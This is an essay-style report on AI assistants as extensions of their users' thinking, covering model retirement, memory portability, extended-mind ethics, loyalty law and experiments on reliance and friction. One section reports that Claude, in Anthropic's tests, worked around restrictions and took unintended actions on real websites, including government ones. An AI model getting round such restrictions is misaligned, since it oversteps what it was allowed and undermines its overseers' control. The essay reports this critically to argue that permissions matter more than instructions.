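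Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of protest in August 2025. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for things such as work, and 27 per cent described an emotional bond. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent also mentioned rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to mention grief. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The correlation does not establish this, since people who write that a company "forced" something on them may already be inclined to talk about rights. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag.

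*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of OpenAI's models, interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of what the new models could do. It cites a researcher's warning that a model good at emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety problem. But many protesters gave reasons that don't depend on attachment. Of the 22,879 posts in which Wu found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 per cent said that nothing equivalent had replaced it. Someone who has spent a year learning which instructions work with a model loses the benefit of that effort when the model is retired, even if they feel little attachment to it.

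OpenAI said it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it then retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, so anyone who had switched to it from GPT-4o in February had to switch again within four weeks. Later notice periods were longer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, an older reasoning model. Ninety days is enough to test a replacement on real work, but users still have no say in whether a model is retired. People who want a model nobody can withdraw have to download one and run it themselves, and few own computers that could run the strongest ones.

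### Taking the memory elsewhere

In December 2025, Altman described a future ChatGPT with "infinite, perfect memory". He pointed out that even the best human assistant can't read all of a person's email or remember every word they have said. In *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, his interviewer, Kantrowitz (2025), saw a business advantage in this, because ChatGPT could become extremely hard to leave. Altman expects people to get to know one AI, invest in it and stay. A memory that is useful because it contains years of someone's life is hard to leave behind, whether or not OpenAI wants to trap anyone.

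Since the memory reaches the model as text, users can move some of it. Anthropic lets people ask their old assistant to write out what it remembers about them and paste the answer into Claude. This takes minutes, but it depends on the old assistant producing a complete and accurate list, and a page of notes is a poor substitute for 909 conversations. It also doesn't transfer the old model's manner. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate that manner before the February deadline. They could only imitate GPT-4o because OpenAI kept the model itself.

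European law helps people take the text with them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and take it to a competitor, or have the company send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data the company observed, such as activity records, but not what it inferred. The tenant can therefore take the note that the flat has two rooms, but has no clear right to take "dislikes confrontation" in the same form. A separate right of access lets the tenant see that entry. The law is weakest for the inferences that make an assistant seem to know its user. The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring continuous, real-time portability, but only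 for services that the European Commission has designated.

### Acting without asking

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken actions nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

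The incidents happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they don't show how often an ordinary user's assistant would do something similar. But they illustrate why an instruction such as "Don't send anything without asking me" is a weak safeguard. It is only text that the model processes and may fail to follow. If the mail program lets the assistant read messages but not send them, the assistant can't send the tenant an unwanted letter even if the model ignores the instruction. Similarly, a payment card with a £50 limit caps what the assistant can spend. A user should therefore judge an agent first by what its permissions allow, and then by what its maker says it will do.

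### If the assistant is part of the person

All six questions become more serious if the assistant is literally part of its user. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, argue that tampering with it could then be a form of assault:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. Outside devices can be among those parts, if they are properly integrated with the person's thinking.
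3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos base the first step on a British legal precedent that bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body responsible for a victim's "mental and other faculties". The judges surely had biological parts in mind. Carter and Palermos reply with the case of Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colour, who has an antenna fixed to his skull that turns colours into sound. The UK passport agency let him wear it in his passport photograph. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. If they had damaged the antenna so that he perceived all the wrong colours, but had not touched his skin, it would seem inadequate to charge them only with damaging his property.

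For the second step, Carter and Palermos require continuous interaction in both directions. Clark and Chalmers set different conditions in 1998. Carter and Palermos imagine malware that wrecks two laptops, one new and the other shaped by its owner's habits over two years. In their view, only the owner of the older laptop has been assaulted. By this standard, the tenant's note store is a poor candidate for part of the tenant's mind, because it only returns what the tenant put in. An assistant that has adapted to the tenant for a year, while the tenant adapted to it, is a much better one. The note store does better under the 1998 conditions, so a court that wanted to apply the argument would first have to choose between theories of the mind.

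A sceptic can object that people can replace a laptop and restore its contents in a few hours, but can't do the same with a brain. Carter and Palermos partly accept this for present devices, but reply that the backup then needs protecting, and that companies holding people's accounts may owe those people far more than anyone has assumed. This applies directly to assistants, whose memories are usually on a company's servers. Carter and Palermos end cautiously, asking only that people take the idea seriously.

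The argument works better against a hacker who scrambles the tenant's stored memory than against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI meant to retire a product, not to injure anyone, even if it could foresee distress. The argument may also apply too broadly. If the assistant is part of the tenant, a company that fixes a security flaw overnight has altered the tenant without permission. Doctors handle that problem by getting patients' consent, and companies could similarly ask users before making any change that noticeably affects how an assistant behaves.

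Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, applies the argument about assault to ownership. If a phone is part of someone's mind, then a person with a two-year contract is paying rent on part of their own mind, and advertisers are buying space in it. Stronge, who runs the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, compares Google to a private gas company and recommends bringing such services under public control, as many cities did with water and electricity. He proposes public funding, open standards, cooperative ownership and perhaps a public AI agency modelled on a health service. He also favours assistants that run on the user's own device, to protect them from commercial and political interference.

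These proposals don't all follow from the same premise. If the assistant is part of the tenant, that is a reason for the tenant, not the city, to own it, just as the importance of kidneys is no reason for the public to own them. The case for public ownership is stronger for the data centres, which no individual could own and which a few companies might otherwise use to dictate terms. But a public agency that ran everyone's assistant could also read everyone's memory, unless the law and the system's design prevented it.

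### If it is only scaffolding

If Rupert is right that such tools support thinking from outside, the charge of assault fails, but most of the user's other claims still hold. The political philosopher Matilda Carter (2025) argues in *Relational equality for extended minds* that people have an interest in surroundings that support the thinking they need for the things they value, whether or not minds extend. If minds do extend, she argues, people also have an interest in the authenticity of the outside parts, meaning that those parts contain nothing the person would deeply reject on reflection.

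The interest in support is enough to make dependence on a company a political matter. Carter contrasts software that people once bought outright with software they now rent and can lose if they miss a payment or the company fails. In April 2025, the phone maker LG announced the end of its software updates, and its remaining customers could do little about it. Carter also discusses landlords, since a home holds and arranges much of what helps a person think. She suspects that renting homes for profit is unjust even with good regulation. The comparison is useful even if one rejects that conclusion. Many countries require landlords to give notice before ending a tenancy and to stay out of the flat unless they have good reason to enter, and these rules don't depend on the flat being part of the tenant's mind.

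Privacy doesn't depend on whether a device extends the mind either. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice John Roberts joked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for part of the human anatomy. Carter and Palermos see the ruling as a step toward their view, but a court can protect a phone simply because it contains so much of a person's private life, as it might protect a diary.

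If an assistant only scaffolds a user's thinking and doesn't extend it, the biggest difference is in the remedy. A user who has lost a useful service might accept a refund and three months' notice. Matilda Carter doubts that compensation is enough when a company has power over something as basic as a person's own thinking, and she thinks justice might require public ownership of the servers. If the assistant is only scaffolding, the case for public ownership needs further support, such as evidence that users have no real alternative.

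### Zuckerberg's private mode

Zuckerberg answers these worries with an agent that serves its user and protects their privacy. In the August essay, he promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see a person's information or give anyone else access to it. He also redefines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within "important legal and safety boundaries".

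The private mode would be a good answer to the question of who can read the memory. Zuckerberg compares it to WhatsApp, but an agent is harder to make private because it has to process the text itself, while a messaging company only has to carry encrypted text between phones. The model must run on the user's own device or on servers built so that the company's staff can't look inside, and outsiders need a way to check this. The essay doesn't explain how Meta would do this. Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which Meta could hardly do for conversations it can't see.

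A completely private agent could still be under Meta's control. Meta would train the model, set its safety limits, decide when to replace it and set the price. As one check, Zuckerberg offers to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. That restrains Zuckerberg but gives users no vote. According to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test*, sceptics see the plan as new branding for a business built on attention and advertising.

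In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, published two days after the essay, Brandtzaeg (2026) makes the more basic objection that giving everybody an agent doesn't give them equal power. Whoever owns the data centres still decides which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Brandtzaeg, who studies media at the University of Oslo, agrees that a single central superintelligence would be dangerous, but argues that spreading agents among billions of people doesn't make a society democratic if a handful of companies own what the agents run on. He also cites a court case in New Mexico, where a judge had just ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing harm from its products, on top of an earlier $375 million penalty. The case concerned child safety on Meta's existing platforms, so it doesn't show how a Meta agent would behave, but it is evidence of what can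 happen when a company's interests diverge from its users'.

Infrastructure owners have limited power, because customers can leave and governments can regulate them. Zuckerberg also plans to release some models openly, and people who run these on their own machines would escape most of the control Brandtzaeg describes. For everyone else, the objection holds to the extent that leaving is difficult, so the ability to export an assistant's memory matters for more than convenience.

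Brandtzaeg's other objection would apply even if every agent were perfectly loyal. Some problems, such as pandemics and climate change, need collective decisions, and billions of agents pursuing private goals don't produce them. Suppose 40 tenants in a building each have an excellent agent. Each might negotiate a smaller rent increase, but none can decide alone whether to replace the shared boiler or whether the city should limit rents. Agents could help the tenants organise a meeting and understand the options. They could also make a meeting less likely, if each tenant gets a good enough deal alone and sees no need to talk to the neighbours. Brandtzaeg fears this outcome and cites research linking heavy chatbot use with loneliness, though lonely people may also turn to chatbots more.

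### Manipulation and loyalty in law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's behaviour. The distortion need not be intended, but the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

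These conditions exclude much of what might worry the tenant. An assistant that steers them towards a removal firm that costs £40 more probably doesn't cause significant harm. One that agrees with every complaint about their partner might, but if the habit was a by-product of training, it would be difficult to show that the company used flattery as a purposefully manipulative technique.

Some American legal scholars want a broader rule. Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies holding sensitive data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those doctors and lawyers owe the people who confide in them. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under this duty, an assistant's maker couldn't sell a landlord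 influence over the advice the assistant gives a tenant, just as the tenant's lawyer can't take the landlord's money. The duty would cover small betrayals that the European ban misses, and users wouldn't have to detect them alone.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by advertising can't be loyal to its users when its directors also owe duties to shareholders. They added that calling such a company a fiduciary might make its business look more trustworthy than it is. The objection is weaker when users, rather than advertisers, pay for the assistant, though a subscription company also profits from customers who find it hard to leave.

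A duty of loyalty would also require someone to decide what a user's best interests are. OpenAI could argue that it was loyal to GPT-4o's most devoted users when it withdrew the model, because it thought some of them relied on the model too much. Many of those users would say that a loyal company would have left the choice to them. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment avoids this dispute by referring to people's goals instead of their interests, but under that definition an agent could loyally help the tenant send a message they will regret by morning.

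## Using and designing an assistant so that it extends thinking

Users decide when to open an assistant, what to ask for and what to do with the reply, regardless of who controls it. Researchers have tested several ways of changing those decisions so that people do more of the thinking themselves. Most of the trials lasted about an hour and used made-up tasks, so they are more useful for choosing what to try than for predicting how much it will help.

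### Answering first, then consulting

The simplest step is to write down an answer before asking the assistant for one. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They read seven documents, some untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays gained points mainly for valid arguments and lost them for errors.

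With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored 3.5 to 3.8 points, compared with 1.9 for those who got it late and 2.8 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who worked alone first scored 5.8, whether or not they got the chatbot later, compared with 4.5 to 4.7 for those who had it from the start. The differences between the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but there is strong evidence that the best timing depends on how much time people have. Working alone first takes time, so it may make the work worse when a deadline is close.

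People who got the chatbot late scored no higher on the 30-minute essay than people who never had it, but the chatbot made their essays less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against averaged 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without the chatbot, and both groups made about as many arguments in total. Some people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour after asking the chatbot for the pros and cons.

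*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a larger benefit. In its experiment, 110 people answered questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 73 per cent, although none of the five AI systems was right more than 66 per cent of the time. People gained more when the AI's confidence was a good sign of whether it was right. Nobody saw the advice before answering, so the experiment can't show that answering first caused the improvement.

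Answering a question before consulting an assistant may not help if the assistant sees the answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios with an assistant's help. The assistant's advice had about one more wrong item for every four more in a person's first ranking. Keeping the first answer out of the conversation is safer, as is turning off stored memory that might contain it.

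People can also change their minds at the wrong times. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they still gave up their answer about 35 per cent of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer about 36 per cent of the time. A user can look for both mistakes by noting each disagreement with the assistant and later recording whose answer was right.

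### Asking for hints

Someone who wants to learn from a task can try it first and ask the assistant to point out mistakes, or ask only for the next step. Hints largely prevented the loss of learning in Bastani and colleagues' school trial. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers, but they had chosen how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which guided use of AI raised later unaided scores by 0.86 standard deviations and unguided use raised them by 0.09. The first gain would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 past about 30 classmates, and the second past three or four.

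In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately inconvenient ones, and alone. One of the inconvenient chatbots replied only with questions. People later recalled about 78 per cent of what they had written with it, compared with 38 per cent for the ordinary chatbot, but each paragraph took about six minutes instead of three. One participant, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, found the questions frustrating.

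Writing alone was faster than using any of the six assistants, and it led to the best recall (88 per cent) and the strongest sense of ownership. People who want to remember a short text may do best to write it without an assistant.

In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 217 of 330 students chose hints that would let them continue thinking, and more than half wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. Hints have failed if the user can follow each one but can't solve a similar problem after closing the chat.

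### Feedback on one's own reliance

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would copy fewer answers if they could see how they had been using an assistant. The 704 participants, all adults in the UK, practised ten fraction problems in August 2026, then solved six new ones without help. One group practised without AI, and the other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

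Two of the groups with AI received feedback after every practice problem. Based on their chats, a language model described the help they had requested, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time. A chart showed how much of the working they had left to the assistant. The feedback never told them how much help to ask for.

Two groups earned points for effort, and one of them also got feedback. A correct answer was worth 10 points if participants used no help or only guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

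| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with effort points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Access to AI alone did not significantly lower performance on the test (62 per cent compared with 65), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. Maier and colleagues think people were less likely to copy because they had to request the answer explicitly. Only 39 per cent of the AI-only group ever did. These participants also knew a test without AI was coming, whereas Liu and colleagues removed their assistant without warning.

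Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the answer to a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The averages changed less because most people never asked for an answer. With the groups combined, people who got feedback asked for the answer on 11.5 per cent of practice problems, compared with 16.5 per cent for those who didn't, and solved about 65.5 per cent of the test problems, compared with 60 per cent. The group without AI solved about as many test problems as the people who got feedback, so feedback may prevent AI use from lowering test performance but doesn't seem to raise performance above what people achieve without AI.

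Both effects passed the researchers' planned tests, which looked only for a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would double the probabilities of results this strong arising by chance to about 5 and 6 per cent, just above the customary limit. The result is promising but needs repeating, preferably with a follow-up test weeks later.

With or without feedback, about the same number of people asked for at least one answer. But after asking for one, people asked for the next one too in 56 per cent of cases with feedback and 70 per cent without it.

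The effort points had no significant effect on copying or test scores. They did make people use the assistant less overall, even though asking for guidance carried no penalty. Money may work better. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people who were paid sought and followed AI advice less often and got more answers right, although the payments rewarded correct answers rather than effort.

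A user can copy the idea by spending ten minutes a week sorting recent chats into guidance, partial answers and complete answers, then redoing one of the complete-answer tasks without the assistant. Nobody has tested this version. The exercise isn't working if the user keeps making the same requests, or if the chats look better but the unaided attempts don't.

A questionnaire can't replace the unaided attempt. In *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, Lu, Chen and Wei (2026) developed a scale for how well people regulate AI's part in their thinking, but it relies on people's ratings of themselves. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, even though their essays and recall differed considerably.

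### Prompts that force a check

Designers can also require people to answer a question about the AI's work before accepting it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if one step changed. The rest did both or neither.

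People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted them most often. But neither group differed reliably from people who got no prompt, which is the comparison a designer needs. In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without a prompt. The paper recommends the assumptions prompt, but its evidence mainly shows that this prompt works better than the what-if questions. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

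Earlier evidence is more encouraging about accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such prompts reduced overreliance more than explanations from the AI did, though the most effective prompts were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) recommends making friction "legible", so that users understand why they have to pause and how to continue.

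People also find ways around a forced check. One of Chen and Gero's chatbots required requests of at least 20 words, so one participant added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Designers can test a prompt by planting errors and counting how many of the errors people catch. A user can count how often a check has changed anything. If 30 checks in a row have changed nothing, either the assistant is very good at that task or the checks have become a formality.

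### Tutoring modes

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that ask guiding questions and explain steps. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, which adds to the evidence that AI tutors can match human ones. In the British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils taught by a supervised AI tutor did at least as well on every measure as pupils who chatted with human tutors.

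These trials don't show that withholding answers caused the learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included Socratic coaches, which guide students by asking questions, in 19 classes, but also tools that explained course material on demand in 25.

A tutor that refuses to give answers is easy to avoid. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physicist describes building one for a class of about fifteen. It was excellent for students willing to engage and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away". *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) warns that students may also stop asking for help if a tutor is too restrictive.

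The tutor may also give away the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) argues that written instructions aren't enough to make a model withhold answers reliably, and uses a separate system to decide each turn what the tutor may reveal. That system's effect on learning still needs a controlled trial. A teacher can spot both failures by comparing practice with a supervised test. Students who do well in practice but badly on the test probably got their practice answers from somewhere instead of working them out.

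### Scoring assistants on user agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on behaviour that supports "human agency", defined as people's capacity to shape their own future through action. Language models wrote and selected 500 requests for each of six behaviours. Another model graded the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting for specific faults. The averages in the table are percentages of the maximum.

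| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Working with an unusual value the user holds | 42 |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 40 |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39 |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 34 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become, for example, the user's partner | 33 |
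| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24 |

In one learning test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling, and wants to work towards the reason without being told it. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions scored 10, while one that just explained the reason scored 0. The average score for learning was low. The typical reply gave users the answer even though they had asked not to be told, so asking for hints may not be enough to get them.

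The other scores are harder to interpret. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. The value tests used odd preferences, such as caring about palindromes, to avoid political and moral disputes. The model's grades agreed moderately well with the average grades of 468 people, who often disagreed among themselves. Each test was a single exchange, so the benchmark can't measure influence that builds up over months.

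These models are now old, and their successors may behave differently. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. A model could raise its score for clarifying questions by asking unnecessary ones. Users can run a small version of the test themselves by asking for a hint without the answer or pasting in a paragraph that contains a known error.

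### A self-test with a coin

A person can't learn from a trial's average result whether an assistant helps them in particular. Someone who does many similar tasks can run a rough trial of their own. Suppose the tenant's new job includes writing five short briefing notes a week. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The tenant takes the notes in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which one of each pair to write with the assistant. Eight weeks give 20 notes of each kind.
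2. The tenant keeps to the result even when a note looks hard. Otherwise the assistant would get the difficult ones.
3. The tenant records the time each note takes and saves the assistant's first drafts.
4. At the end, a colleague grades all 40 notes out of 100, in random order and without knowing which are which.

The notes written with the assistant average 74 and the others 68, and both sets have a standard deviation of 10. The 6-point gain has a standard error of 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 12.4 points, so the assistant may make no difference or help a great deal.

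With 20 notes in each set, the tenant has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points. The same chance of detecting a 6-point difference would require about 44 notes in each set, or 18 weeks, and a 3-point difference would require about 175, or well over a year. Maier and colleagues planned for 139 people in each group to detect a difference that small relative to the spread of scores, even with a one-sided test, which needs a smaller sample.

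Large differences do show up. If the notes took 30 minutes with the assistant and 50 without, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, the saving would be between 12 and 28 minutes. The colleague could also grade the saved first drafts. If these averaged 76 and the finished notes 74, the tenant's changes might be making the notes worse, though a gap that small could be chance.

A fall in the unaided scores may also be a sign that the skill is fading. Suppose the first ten average 70 and the last ten average 66. The interval for that change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 5, which is reason to continue the test but not yet to worry. If the scores with the assistant fell by the same amount, the notes probably became harder. Steady unaided scores wouldn't prove that using the assistant for every note is safe, because writing half the notes alone is itself practice.

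### Friction and paternalism

Many of these measures deliberately make an assistant less convenient. An adult who needs a letter by noon may reasonably resent an assistant that first asks what they think the letter should say. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a user wants now for the sake of their long-term good, and who is entitled to define that good.

One reply is that users can choose friction for themselves. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch it on and off depending on the task. On Frankfurt's account, this can support autonomy. Someone who turns on a study mode on Sunday so that they won't give in to wanting a quick answer on Wednesday is trying to make sure they act on the desires they endorse. But they can also turn it off on Wednesday. A designer could delay the change by an hour, provided the user had agreed to this beforehand.

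*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) challenges the argument that relying on an assistant is fine if users choose it, since people who have gradually handed over their judgement may be entirely satisfied. That possibility doesn't justify overriding satisfied users, who may have judged well. The paper proposes looking at whether people had real alternatives when they made a decision, whether their reasons were their own and whether they could disagree. A company can examine those things without deciding what its users should want.

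*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes assistants that ask questions instead of nudging people towards a chosen result. This leaves the conclusion to the user, but the choice of question still steers them. Asking the tenant what they would miss about their partner pushes them towards staying, while asking what they have put up with pushes them towards leaving. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a more modest role for the assistant, as an adviser who gives guidance but isn't a moral authority.

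Paternalism is a much stronger objection to some measures than to others. Hints that a user requests don't override their wishes, and the feedback in Maier and colleagues' experiment left every answer available. Hiding a chatbot's reply from an adult who has asked to see it needs a better justification. Piumsomboon gives an intermediate example, a calendar that asks for confirmation before its user cancels a rest day. The user can still cancel and can see why the calendar asked.

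### Skills to keep and skills to give up

Friction is worth accepting only for a skill that the user has reason to keep. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* borrows a comparison from the writer Ted Chiang, that homework is the gym and not the job. An AI that does the homework is like a forklift at the gym. In a warehouse, though, refusing to use the forklift would be silly, so the same task may call for an assistant at work and none while learning. For the tenant's briefing notes, a reasonable division might be:

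| Skill | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and sorting references | Give up | Mistakes are easy to see, and the skill is quick to relearn |
| Polishing routine sentences | Mostly give up | The tenant can still tell whether a sentence says what they mean |
| Checking claims against the documents | Keep | Without it, the tenant can't tell when the assistant is wrong |
| Deciding what the note should recommend | Keep | The tenant has to defend the recommendation and answer for it |
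| Explaining the subject without notes | Keep, if the job involves meetings | Nobody can wait while the tenant consults an assistant |

The choices would differ for someone else. A person who wants to become a novelist should keep polishing sentences, and enjoying mental arithmetic is reason enough to do it. A trainee may need to format references once or twice to learn to recognise a bad one.

None of these trials shows how much practice is enough to keep a skill, and Clark, who calls for careful habits, doesn't give a number either. After the eight weeks, the tenant could write one note in five without the assistant, have a colleague grade those notes blind, and write more without it if the scores keep falling.
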